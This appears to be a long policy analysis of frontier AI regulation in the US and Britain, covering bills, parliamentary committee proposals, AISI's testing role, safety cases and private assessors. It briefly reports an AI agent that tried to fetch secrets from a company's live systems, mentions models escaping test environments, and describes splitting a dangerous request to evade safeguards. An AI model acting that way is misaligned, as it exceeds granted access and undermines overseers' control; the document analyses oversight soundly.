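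Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have held talks with Democrat Amy Klobuchar about a duty of care for AI developers, with government auditors to check on them. A duty of care is a general obligation to avoid causing foreseeable harm, similar to the broad duty in Britain's 1974 safety law. Without detailed rules, developers might not learn what the duty requires until a court rules against them. Unlike IVOs, government auditors wouldn't depend on developers for business, but the government would have to compete with AI companies to hire auditors.

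Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants to make government review mandatory. He has also proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that houses CAISI, would write security standards for organisations that use AI agents. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would also rely on NIST for standards. Her framework would require developers to report dangerous cyber capabilities and unsafe attempts to have AI improve itself, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

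NIST has the technical experience that the FRONTIER Act's new office would lack. But it is mainly a scientific body whose standards companies usually follow by choice, and making it a regulator might discourage them from sharing information with it. Having NIST write standards would also not settle who decides whether a developer has met them.

Other bills would divide the work differently. Crowell & Moring describe a proposal by Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security shut down AI systems that cause certain catastrophes. If Congress passed both this and the FRONTIER Act, two departments could claim power over the same model, and Lieu's bill would have to mention the FRONTIER Act's emergency section to avoid a conflict. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal agency to protect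 the public from AI.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

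Trahan may do so without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her revision would also require more incident reports and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The details of these requirements will matter because automated research is the risk for which Anthropic found it hardest to define a threshold.

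Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override him. In March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with a bill that leaves stricter state laws in force. Dropping the ban on state laws could win Democratic votes but lose Trahan the Republican votes she needs.

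The choice of who can stop a model has also become more partisan. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, influenced how he handled alleged chip smuggling. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Whatever the investigation finds, Democrats may be reluctant to give Lutnick sole power to suspend a model, or to decide that a warning from an IVO doesn't justify a suspension.

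## British proposals for frontier AI: ministers set acceptable risk, or one regulator sets policy and enforces it

Britain has no statute regulating frontier AI development. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, can examine a model before release only if the developer agrees. Two parliamentary committees called for legislation in the autumn of 2026. One wants ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable and a new regulator to enforce their decision, while the other wants a single independent body to write binding codes and punish companies that break them. The government has so far proposed a narrower measure, an AI clause in a cyber security bill.

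### Testing by agreement

The government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October that it had more than 100 technical specialists (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). They were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to find dangers early and see whether the safeguards worked. The EU's AI Office has legal powers that AISI lacks, but far fewer safety specialists.

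AISI's access to models has failed at least twice. In 2024 a committee of MPs raised concerns about reports that AISI couldn't get some models for testing before release, according to Computer Weekly, although the developers had agreed to provide access at a summit in Britain the year before. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining such models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. AISI was testing again by 12 October, after ministers spent weeks talking to the companies and the American government, including at a gathering of AI developers that the King held at a Scottish country house.

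A British law could have fixed the first problem more easily than the second. Parliament could require developers to hand over a model before selling it in Britain. But if the United States forbade an American company to share the model, the company could obey both governments only by not selling the model in Britain.

AISI can't make a developer delay a release, whatever its tests find. It can warn the developer and advise ministers, who do listen. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs parts of a letter from AISI. According to the letter, quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, AISI believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

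The government had earlier promised to go further by consulting on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models and putting AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Media reports at the time, noted in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, said the planned bill would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. Arm's-length status would have given AISI more independence from ministers but wouldn't necessarily have made it a regulator, since the stated aim of the statutory footing was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers.

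### The trade committee: ministers decide and a regulator enforces

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in British AI law. The first is that nobody has officially defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much. Developers told this cross-party committee of MPs that they wouldn't release an unsafe model. But according to SCL, the evidence showed that companies use different safety thresholds and each judges whether its own models meet them.

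The committee thinks decisions about what risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". AISI would give ministers technical evidence, and a new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the resulting requirements. The committee wants the government to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session to set this up.

Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to provide evidence for their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. The regulator could require that the claims be independently verified. It could also pause dangerous training or testing, delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and suspend a service whose risks the developer couldn't control. A significant change in a model's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The controls would apply during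 development as well as after release, so they could cover a model that escapes from its developer's test environment.

The verification would achieve more if ministers set a limit on acceptable risk. An evaluator can test whether a model stays within the developer's own limit, but not whether that limit is strict enough. Without a limit from ministers, the regulator would have to devise its own, as Britain's nuclear and workplace safety regulators did.

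Ministers are unlikely to define acceptable risk as a precise number. They might say that no model may give "significant" help to someone trying to cause mass deaths. Someone would then have to decide what counts as significant, who should take part in the tests and how long they should have. An AI bill could have the regulator draft these details and a minister sign them, as in workplace safety. The bill would need to say who may change them, because the committee also wants regulation flexible enough to keep pace with the technology.

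The regulator's powers would also have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledges, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could restrict the sale of an American model but would struggle to stop its developer from training it in the United States. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to control because a developer can't recall the copies. The committee therefore wants stronger safeguards before any release that can't be reversed.

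Strict rules could also leave Britain with fewer models or later access to them. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites GovAI research that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. No frontier AI statute caused the British delays, because Britain didn't have one. But companies already seem to treat Britain as a market they can serve later.

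### The human rights committee: one body writes and enforces the codes

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for Parliament to pass a bill of general principles covering every stage from an AI system's design to its use. A new statutory body, independent of government, would publish and enforce "mandatory codes of practice", according to Mondaq. It would also investigate companies, punish those that didn't comply and keep a public record of incidents.

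Because these codes would be mandatory, they would bind companies directly, unlike the Health and Safety Executive's codes. They would therefore in effect be delegated rules, written by the body that enforces them, as in banking.

Parliament would still make some decisions about acceptable risk. The committee wants the bill to ban certain practices outright, such as subliminal manipulation and inappropriate use of biometric data, after a public consultation on the details. Companies would also have to take care to prevent "an unacceptable risk to human rights", in the words of ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Unless the bill defined "unacceptable", the new body would probably have to do so in its codes.

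High-risk systems would need approval in advance, a much stronger check than the EU's review, which doesn't hold up a release. Computer Weekly reports that Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and its data protection and equality regulators currently can't approve or refuse a new AI product before launch. At the same hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, compared AI to medicines, which do great good and great damage and have their own regulator.

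The comparison supports having a specialist regulator, but approving an AI model is harder than approving a drug. A drug company seeks approval to treat a particular disease and submits trials on patients who have it. The reviewer of a general-purpose model would have to consider a vast range of uses, including some its developer has never thought of. The existing regulators preferred a coordinating body to a single "super-regulator", partly because AI is a general-purpose technology. They also had an interest in keeping their own responsibilities.

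The table compares the two proposals with the present position.

| Task | Now | Trade committee | Human rights committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what risk is acceptable | Each developer | Ministers, with evidence from AISI | Parliament bans some practices; the new body's codes add detail |
| Check a developer's safety claims | The developer, with AISI tests if it agrees | Independent evaluators, whom the regulator can require | Prior approval for high-risk systems |
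| Act against a developer | No frontier AI regulator | New regulator can pause, prohibit or suspend | New body can investigate and impose sanctions |

The two committees disagree partly because they studied different harms. The human rights committee was concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge a decision, as well as loss of control over AI. Government departments use AI too, and human rights law exists partly to protect people from the government. The case for an independent rule-writer is strong when the government uses AI, because a minister who set the acceptable error rate for a system that detects benefit fraud would be setting a limit for the minister's own colleagues.

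The trade committee's first concern was frontier AI, where a limit on catastrophic risk would affect the whole country's safety, economy and relations with the United States. Voters have good reason to want someone they can vote out to set that limit. But ministers have a conflict of interest here too. Burnham's new Cabinet committee on AI is responsible for both realising the technology's opportunities and managing its dangers. Britain ended a similar dual role in offshore oil after Piper Alpha.

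A single body could handle both kinds of harm, and people would know where to complain, but it might spend most of its time on the common problems. If it received 10,000 complaints about recruitment software every year, it would struggle to keep its best engineers working on a catastrophe that had never happened. The human rights committee would reduce the burden by giving low-risk systems fewer duties, but the new body would still need a separate team for frontier models.

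### How principles could become rules

Researchers had already proposed in 2025 that Britain create a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. This approach is appealing because nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. The regulator can start with broad duties, see how developers meet them, and turn the methods that work into specific rules.

For example, the law might begin by requiring each developer to protect its model weights from theft by the attackers most likely to want them. In the first year, the regulator might examine how each company does this and find one where a single engineer could copy the weights unnoticed. It would tell that company to fix the problem and publish an anonymized account for the others. By the third year, every leading developer might require two people to approve access, and the regulator would make this a rule.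 New companies could then read the requirement before building their systems.

Other duties, such as those on automated research, would have to stay general for longer because the definitions are still changing. Until they settle, the regulator would have to judge each developer's argument individually, and developers would know less about what it expected.

A principles-based regulator might also never write down what it had learned, which would leave developers guessing, as British nuclear operators do. Parliament could require it to review its decisions every year and either turn settled practices into rules or explain why it had not.

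Basing rules on common practice is also dangerous because all the developers might be doing too little. If five companies each test a model for a month when six months are necessary, a rule requiring a month of testing makes an inadequate precaution official. The common practice shows that companies can afford a month of testing, and perhaps that it suits the competition between them, but not that it is enough. The regulator would still need to get a level of acceptable risk from somewhere else.

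The proposal also leaves open which body should adopt the detailed rules. The human rights committee recommends that the regulator write binding codes itself, which would be faster. Having a minister sign the codes would give the public someone to blame if the codes permitted too much risk. A bill could combine the two approaches by having ministers adopt the limits on risk and the regulator adopt technical rules on how to show compliance, but it would have to specify which rules belonged in which category.

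### The clause in the cyber security bill

The government has not introduced a bill like either committee's. It chose to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the 2018 rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. The Bill extends those rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It also increases the fines and requires regulated organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

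On 12 October Narayan said the government was considering how to use the Bill against AI-driven attacks and loss of control, including how organisations could identify and report near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, told ITPro that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She also worried that reporting duties might apply only to the victims of an incident, not to the company that made the model.

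The government tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as understanding how AI cyber security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Two commentators describe the new AI clause very differently.

Smith considers it sweeping. In her account, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and impose sanctions on those that refused. Under the clause, a developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the Bill if an energy company or data centre used its model, or built something on its open-weight one.

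Jack Miller, in *Cyber security*, considers the clause too weak. He writes that it lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, a system that can act by itself. He objects that a company can't lose oversight it never had. In the Commons, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he replied that he might have to write to her.

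Both could be right, because a clause can cover many companies but apply only in rare circumstances. If an incident has to happen first, the government could investigate a developer in California after its agent had shut down a British water company, but couldn't examine the same agent the week before. The minister's answer wasn't clear enough to show which reading is correct, and developers can't prepare for an inspection unless the government can say what would lead to one.

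At Miller's own company, HelmGuard, an AI agent tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, and its defences stopped the attempt. Because no harm resulted, a company would report such an event under the Bill voluntarily, if at all. Narayan had mentioned near misses as something the strengthened Bill might address. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so a regulator can learn from them before anyone is hurt.

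Sector regulators such as Ofgem, the energy regulator, know how power companies work but would struggle to evaluate a frontier model. The Tony Blair Institute found that many British regulators lack technical AI expertise. AISI has that expertise, so ministers would probably ask it to help with inspections and testing. But if its staff took part in a compulsory inspection, developers would have reason to see AISI as part of the enforcement system, even though Parliament had never decided to make it a regulator.

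The details will come in delegated rules, after consultation with industry. Parliament can normally accept or reject such rules but not amend them, so the Bill was its main chance to limit the powers. Smith complained that the government introduced the clause at the last stage that allowed substantial amendments, and expected 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. MPs did debate the Bill after the Lords had added AI agents to it, but the minister's reply to Onwurah suggests that the debate left important questions open.

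The government rejected another amendment, proposed by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, that would have created a "kill switch" for AI. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the government argued that Britain can't simply turn AI off, and that blocking a model at home wouldn't prevent people from building or misusing it elsewhere. This is a good argument against relying on a kill switch, but a weaker one against having any power to stop a model. Barring British hospitals from using a dangerous model would protect their patients, even if hospitals abroad kept using it.

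The Bill had still not become law at the start of December. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that ministers would table another amendment, committing the government to review whether the new rules should also cover government services. A few days earlier, an attack that Burnham said was enabled by AI tools had hit the Department for Work and Pensions.

### Should AISI become the regulator?

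Britain could save time by giving AISI legal powers instead of creating another body. The trade committee opposes this, and Ros Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that AISI is already treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

The case for keeping AISI separate rests largely on developers' trust. They let its staff examine unreleased models and look for weaknesses in their safeguards. If the same staff could fine a developer for what they found, the developer's lawyers would probably want to approve every answer, and its engineers would volunteer less information. The trade committee says voluntary cooperation and access to talent have made AISI's work possible, and it wants to protect both.

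Recruitment might suffer too, because a researcher who joins AISI to study new models may not want to spend months preparing evidence for a court case. An institute that only gives advice can also admit that it is unsure, as AISI did in its letter to Burnham, whereas a regulator that did so would make its decision easier to challenge.

But if AISI relies on goodwill, a developer can withdraw access whenever it likes. That gives AISI a reason to avoid criticism that would annoy the developer, much as a private auditor has a reason to please its client. Legal powers would remove that pressure.

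The other main reason to combine the two is that very few people can test a frontier model well. A new regulator with a technical team half the size of AISI's would need about 50 more of them, and would probably hire many from AISI. Developers might then have to explain the same model to two teams, who could disagree about it. A regulator that hired fewer experts would depend on other people's judgement, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with the 737 MAX.

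The trade committee's proposal reduces this problem by letting AISI provide the evidence. But AISI can't keep the developers' full trust if everything it learns goes to an enforcer. Suppose AISI discovers, ten days before a release, that a user can get past a model's biological-weapons safeguards by splitting one dangerous request into several harmless-looking ones. At present, AISI tells the developer, which can fix the problem or release the model anyway. A separate regulator could delay the release if AISI passed on the finding. If the law barred AISI from passing it on, the regulator might learn about the weakness only after someone had exploited it.

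Parliament could settle this by specifying which findings AISI must share with the regulator. It could, for example, keep early research confidential but require AISI to report any serious weakness that a developer had not fixed before release. It could also make access for testing compulsory while leaving fines and bans to the regulator. Developers would be less open, but they would know in advance which findings the regulator would see, and AISI wouldn't have to negotiate access to each new model. This seems better than making AISI the regulator, as long as the regulator has enough experts of its own to understand and question AISI's results.

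The government is giving AISI more to do without changing its legal status. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluations of their models. If those standards later became binding, AISI would have helped write the rules and tested models against them, and developers would find it hard to distinguish AISI from a regulator.

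## The arguments over which body should hold which task

Most proposals for dividing the work draw on five arguments. The first is that politicians should set the acceptable level of risk because it is a value judgement. The second is that regulators should write the rules because they have the technical knowledge. The third is that whoever writes the rules shouldn't also judge cases under them. The fourth is that splitting the tasks causes delay and conflicting demands. The fifth is that private assessors can do work that governments lack the staff to do. Each argument is partly right, but no division of the work satisfies all five.

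### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

One argument for having politicians decide how much risk people should have to live with is that expertise can't settle the question. The people who might suffer should have some say, and in a democracy they get it mainly by voting, so someone they can vote out should make the decision.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield finds a "democratic deficit" in present arrangements, because AI companies and industry-led standards bodies choose the level of risk with little government oversight. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball reaches a similar view out of distrust of regulators. AI threatens the income of powerful groups such as lawyers, doctors and teachers. Ball thinks that legislatures should weigh these groups' interests against the public's,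 and that a central regulator would let politicians avoid doing so.

Politicians have weak incentives to choose well. A minister who accepted a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster would have a 99.6% chance of getting through a four-year term without one, while the investment that a lax limit attracted might arrive within months. Foreigners who could die in the disaster have no vote. But company executives and regulators' staff face the same temptations with less public scrutiny, so these weak incentives seem a better reason to make ministers publish the expert advice they received than to give the decision to someone else.

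Ministers may also refuse to decide, as they did for decades in British nuclear power. A statute could set them a deadline, and they might find the task easier if they didn't have to pick a number. Hadfield suggests comparing an AI model with what people can already do. For example, a government could require that no model make a terrorist group more likely to develop a biological weapon than it would be with existing non-AI tools. A minister could defend that in an interview. A developer also couldn't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's, since the comparison leaves out AI. Taken literally, though, this standard forbids any increase in risk, so somebody would still have to decide how much of an increase is too small to matter.

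### Who knows enough to write the rules

A safety rule helps only if it requires something that works. Finding out what works takes technical knowledge, and a specialist regulator has more of it than a minister's department. The regulator should therefore write the rules.

Developers know more than legislators, regulators or standards bodies. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that all three lack the expertise to specify what a safety framework should contain. It gives the example of elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. An evaluator might give the model extra tools, rephrase the questions or train it further on the task. The best method differs between models, and the company's staff usually know which one suits theirs. If knowledge were all that mattered, developers would write the rules, which is close to what happens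 now.

Hadfield explains why governments are further behind in AI than in older industries. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, and patents disclose how many important inventions work. But the methods behind the leading AI models are trade secrets, and training a comparable model costs too much for a university. A law that gave the regulator access to developers' records and staff would narrow this gap, but the regulator would still need people who could understand what they saw.

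Schuett and colleagues also ask how easily any body that might write a requirement can update the text, whether its interests match the public's, and whether a higher authority can supervise it. A developer can update its framework in a day, but it profits from weak requirements. Schuett and colleagues therefore want developers to choose their own methods at first, while a regulator judges the results.

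### From principles to rules

A rule prescribes or forbids something specific, such as driving above 70 miles per hour. A principle sets an aim, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and leaves the driver to work out what that requires. To write a rule, officials have to know in advance what safe behaviour looks like. With a principle they can wait and judge each case, but drivers can't be certain what speed is legal.

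Principles adapt better to new technology, and they reward companies that invent better precautions. Rules are easier to check, but companies may do only the minimum or exploit gaps in the rules. Volkswagen, for example, designed diesel cars that passed official emissions tests but polluted far more on the road.

Schuett and colleagues argue that how specific a rule should be is a matter of degree, to be decided separately for each requirement. They assessed nine safety practices that the British government had listed in 2023, and concluded that reporting duties could already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. They thought duties to test models for dangerous capabilities should stay general, because the methods were still changing and experts disagreed about which safeguards were enough.

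"From Principles to Rules" recommends that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risk at an acceptable level. Regulators would supervise developers closely, perhaps by stationing staff permanently in their offices, and would have the power to correct bad practices. Governments would also urgently hire experts. As good methods emerged and regulators learned to recognise them, governments would turn more of the principles into rules.

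Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions that this plan depends on. They accept that more specific rules might be better if some of these assumptions are wrong. The assumptions can be partly checked against events since 2024.

| Assumption | Evidence since 2024 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Still true: Anthropic redefined its automated-research threshold twice in 2026 |
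| Many safety practices are immature | Still true of tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Developers are best placed to invent better practices | Probably still true, since outsiders depend on them for access |
| Developers' interests differ from the public's | Supported by Anthropic's argument that it can't afford to stop alone |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Less true of Britain's AISI, which isn't a regulator; still largely true of the EU's AI Office |
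| Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Largely untested in AI |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Weaker for smaller companies, which the FRONTIER Act would reach at $50 million of revenue |

The sixth assumption matters most. It is plausible when the reviewer only has to find mistakes. A reviewer can notice that a developer tested a model without letting it reason step by step, even if the reviewer couldn't have designed the test. But to approve a framework, the reviewer has to know whether the evidence is sufficient, which takes much of the same knowledge as writing a rule. A regulator with few experts could therefore be fairly reliable when it rejects a framework but unreliable when it approves one.

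Ball doubts that governments will build the expertise the plan requires. His example is the American bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls have support from both parties, yet Congress has underfunded the bureau, which runs on outdated computer systems. He concedes that the British and American AI institutes hired capable people, so maintaining funding and equipment seems to be a bigger obstacle than attracting talent.

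Waiting to write rules also has a drawback that was harder to see in 2024. Schuett and colleagues wrote that companies' frameworks typically included a promise to pause if the developer couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. Anthropic has since made its promise conditional on what competitors do. If a government had turned the promise into a rule while companies still accepted it, Anthropic could not have withdrawn it alone. But acting early would have been risky too, because the rule might have forced careful developers to stop while foreign ones continued.

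### Safety cases compared with specific rules

A regulator that starts with principles needs a way to judge whether a company has met them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes the safety case, which British nuclear and offshore operators already use. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

A safety case has four parts. The scope describes the model, who can use it and how long the argument stays valid. The objective defines what counts as safe enough. The argument explains why the model meets the objective, and the evidence supports each step. In a sample case by Buhl and colleagues, the scope allows for one year of improvement in the methods people use to get more out of the model. Once the methods improve by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

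A safety case must show that a company followed its safety framework and also justify the framework itself, for example by explaining why models below a certain threshold are safe to release. This makes it well suited to an adequacy review.

| | Specific rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| New technology | Can become outdated and preserve poor methods | The developer can use whatever method suits the model |
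| Who has to find good methods | The regulator | The developer |
| Public scrutiny | Usually short, public and clear | Often long, technical and partly secret |
| Consistency | Similar companies get similar answers | Depends on the reviewer's judgement |
| Main work for the regulator | Writing rules and updating them | Examining each case individually |

Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit frontier AI because rules are hard to write, developers have most of the information, and only a few wealthy companies are involved. They are less certain whether safety cases or rules better resist manipulation and excessive industry influence. A company can exploit a gap in a rule or persuade a reviewer with a bad argument. Companies can also lobby the people who write a rule, but a private review gives officials more room to do favours.

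Experience in other industries doesn't settle whether safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way, and critics say they give false assurance. Before relying on safety cases, a regulator could test its own ability to review them by collecting them for information only, without the power to block a release, and checking whether its staff found serious errors. New York's new office could run this trial at little expense if its power to add reporting duties allows it, but the trial would offer little protection in the meantime.

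A legislature could also combine the two methods by setting rules for reporting, minimum security and the acceptable level of risk, and asking for a safety case on everything else. The reviewer would then have a fixed standard for acceptable risk, which is the most political question, and more freedom on the technical ones.

### When the rule-writer is also the judge

People who want separate bodies for writing rules and judging cases argue that officials who wrote a rule will be reluctant to admit that it was a bad one. They add that these officials may enforce what they meant instead of what they wrote, although a company can obey only the text. A separate judge would have less pride at stake and would know only what the company knew.

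On the other side, the people who judge cases are the first to find out which rules don't work. Britain's banking regulator can correct its own rulebook when a bank finds a loophole. If another body wrote the rules, the regulator would have to persuade it to act while the bank kept using the loophole. A court that hears appeals can provide much of the independence without this delay.

Separation also achieves less when the rules are vague, because the body that judges frameworks then ends up writing rules, whatever its legal title.

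Suppose a law requires "adequate" testing of a model's safeguards. In the first year, the reviewer rejects one developer's framework because ten testers spent only a week attacking the model. The reviewer's staff mention in a private meeting that 30 testers working for a month would be enough, and the company agrees. The next year, the reviewer asks the same of a second company, because it would be unfair to ask for less. Consultants who worked for both companies then advise a third to budget for the same.

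By now the industry has a rule that no one formally adopted, without public comment or a minister's signature. Nobody asked whether ten better testers would find more weaknesses than 30 average ones. A new company that can't afford the right consultants won't know the rule exists. An established company could challenge it in court, but would risk annoying the people who will review its next model. The British nuclear taskforce of 2025 found that nuclear operators reason in much the same way.

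Unwritten rules can also be too weak. If the reviewer had accepted ten testers and a week, the second company would have asked for the same treatment. A weak requirement would be harder to discover than an excessive one, because everyone who knew about it would have been happy with it.

### Getting the unwritten rules into the open

Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review safety cases, explain individual decisions, or let outsiders audit their work. Explaining decisions is probably the most useful of these, because it shows how the regulator reviewed real cases and not only how it intended to.

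An AI regulator would find it difficult to publish the reasons for its decisions. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker, and removing a company's name would do little to hide its identity when there are only five or six leading developers. But the regulator could publish the standard it applied without describing the weakness it found. A finding such as "The tests were inadequate because no tester had experience of attacking similar safeguards" would help the next company and be of almost no use to an attacker. An independent auditor with access to the full files could check that the published reasons were the real ones.

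Guidance is quick to write and easy to correct. But companies tend to treat it as binding, as British nuclear designers do, so a regulator can end up imposing requirements that no minister approved. One remedy is to let a company propose a different method and require the regulator, if it rejects the method, to explain in writing why it falls short. This would be tedious for the regulator, but it would have to check whether the method it prefers is actually safer or just familiar.

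Time limits protect developers from a reviewer that never decides, but lawmakers have to specify what happens when the time runs out. If the developer may then release the model, an overworked reviewer will inadvertently approve dangerous models by missing the deadline. But the limit achieves little if the developer must keep waiting. A compromise would let the reviewer extend the deadline once, with published reasons, and pause it while the developer gathers missing evidence.

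Review deadlines will not work without enough staff. If five developers each released four important models a year, there would be 20 models to review. A team that works 220 days a year and needs 30 working days per model can complete about seven reviews, so 20 models would need three teams. If the government paid for only one, most reviews would be late or superficial.

Appeals let companies contest unreasonable demands, and they produce public decisions that others can learn from. But because lenient decisions rarely reach a court, appeals could gradually push the reviewer towards leniency. A legislature could correct this by letting an expert body, such as AISI in Britain or the scientific panel in the EU, ask for a second review. The legislature would also have to decide whether a model stays off the market during an appeal. If sales are allowed, a developer could earn a year's revenue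 from a model it expects to lose the right to sell.

Turning settled practice into rules at regular intervals completes the plan of Schuett and colleagues. It also gives a minister or legislature a chance to reject a standard that developed in private. For example, the government could ask the public whether 30 testers for a month is the right requirement, and let the regulator explain what it had learned from applying that requirement. The new rule should expire unless renewed, because rules can outlive their usefulness. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after finding that the rules were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island.

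Publishing reasons should come first, because the other remedies depend on it. A company can't appeal effectively against a standard it has never seen, and a minister can't turn a practice into a rule without knowing what the practice is.

### Delay and conflicting demands

The argument against splitting the tasks between bodies is that each handover takes time and each extra body has its own priorities. A developer might have to wait for one body to finish before the other starts, and then find that it can't satisfy both.

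In aviation, most of the delay in making rules came from technical work and consultation, whether one body or two made the rule, which weakens the argument that political approval slows rulemaking. But the political step still added nearly a year in Europe, which is a long time given how fast AI changes. The regulator could handle urgent cases if it had an emergency power to make temporary rules, which would lapse unless ministers confirmed them within six months.

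Developers usually face conflicting demands when two bodies share the same task. If a safety regulator and a data regulator can each tell a developer how long to keep records of its users' requests, they may give incompatible orders. Conflict is less likely if a minister sets a limit on risk and a regulator checks whether a model meets it, because the developer then faces one limit and one reviewer. A legislature can divide the tasks and avoid most conflicts by giving each decision to one body and stating whose order prevails when decisions overlap.

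### Can private assessors be both paid and independent?

Supporters of private assessors argue that governments can't hire enough experts, while private firms can pay more and raise money from investors. They also expect competition to encourage the firms to develop better tests. The government would then need only enough staff to supervise the assessors. But developers choose and pay the assessors, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

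Hadfield developed her proposal, called a regulatory market, with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses several private firms, each of which works out its own technical requirements for achieving it. Every developer must hire one of these firms and follow its requirements. A developer is in good standing with the government as long as it remains so with its firm.

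Companies could easily exploit this arrangement if nobody watched the private regulators. Hadfield responds that a regulator that fails to achieve the outcome set by the government loses its licence and therefore all of its customers. The government can withdraw the licence because other private regulators can take over. She also argues that public regulators have conflicts of interest too, since politicians want donations and officials may want jobs in the industry. She thinks private regulators are probably no easier to capture, and may be harder.

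Frontier AI may have too few developers for a regulatory market to work. If three private regulators compete for six developers, each has two customers on average, and losing one would cut its income by about half. That loss would be immediate, while the loss of a licence is uncertain and may be years away. The government would also hesitate to close one of only three regulators. Hadfield recognises that a regulatory market needs enough scale for competition, so the idea may suit widely used AI products, such as recruitment software, better than the most advanced models.

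The closest existing example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve FINRA's rules. FINRA shows that a private body can regulate an industry under public supervision, but it has no competitors, so it doesn't show that competition between such bodies works.

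Ball's version is voluntary. A developer could have a private body certify that it meets a high standard of care, and people harmed by someone who misused its model could then not sue the developer for damages. The FRONTIER Act would protect the assessor from most lawsuits, whereas Ball would protect the developer. He compares AI with the telephone network, whose owners don't have to compensate every victim of phone fraud. He also thinks lawsuits compensate victims inefficiently, because only about half of the money reaches them.

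The voluntary scheme might attract careful developers that fear lawsuits. A reckless developer might prefer to risk being sued, especially if a disaster would bankrupt it anyway. A company worth $10 billion can't pay $100 billion in damages, so the extra $90 billion gives it no more reason to be careful. Ball proposes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, but strict certifiers have no power over a company that never applies to them.

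Both proposals leave an important task with government. Hadfield writes that the integrity of her model "rests entirely" on the government's ability to regulate the private firms. Ball worries that powerful interest groups would lobby a central AI regulator, but they could also lobby the office that authorises the certifiers. Private assessors can reduce the number of experts a government needs, but it still needs some who can tell a careful assessor from a careless one.

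### Reviewing the company instead of the model

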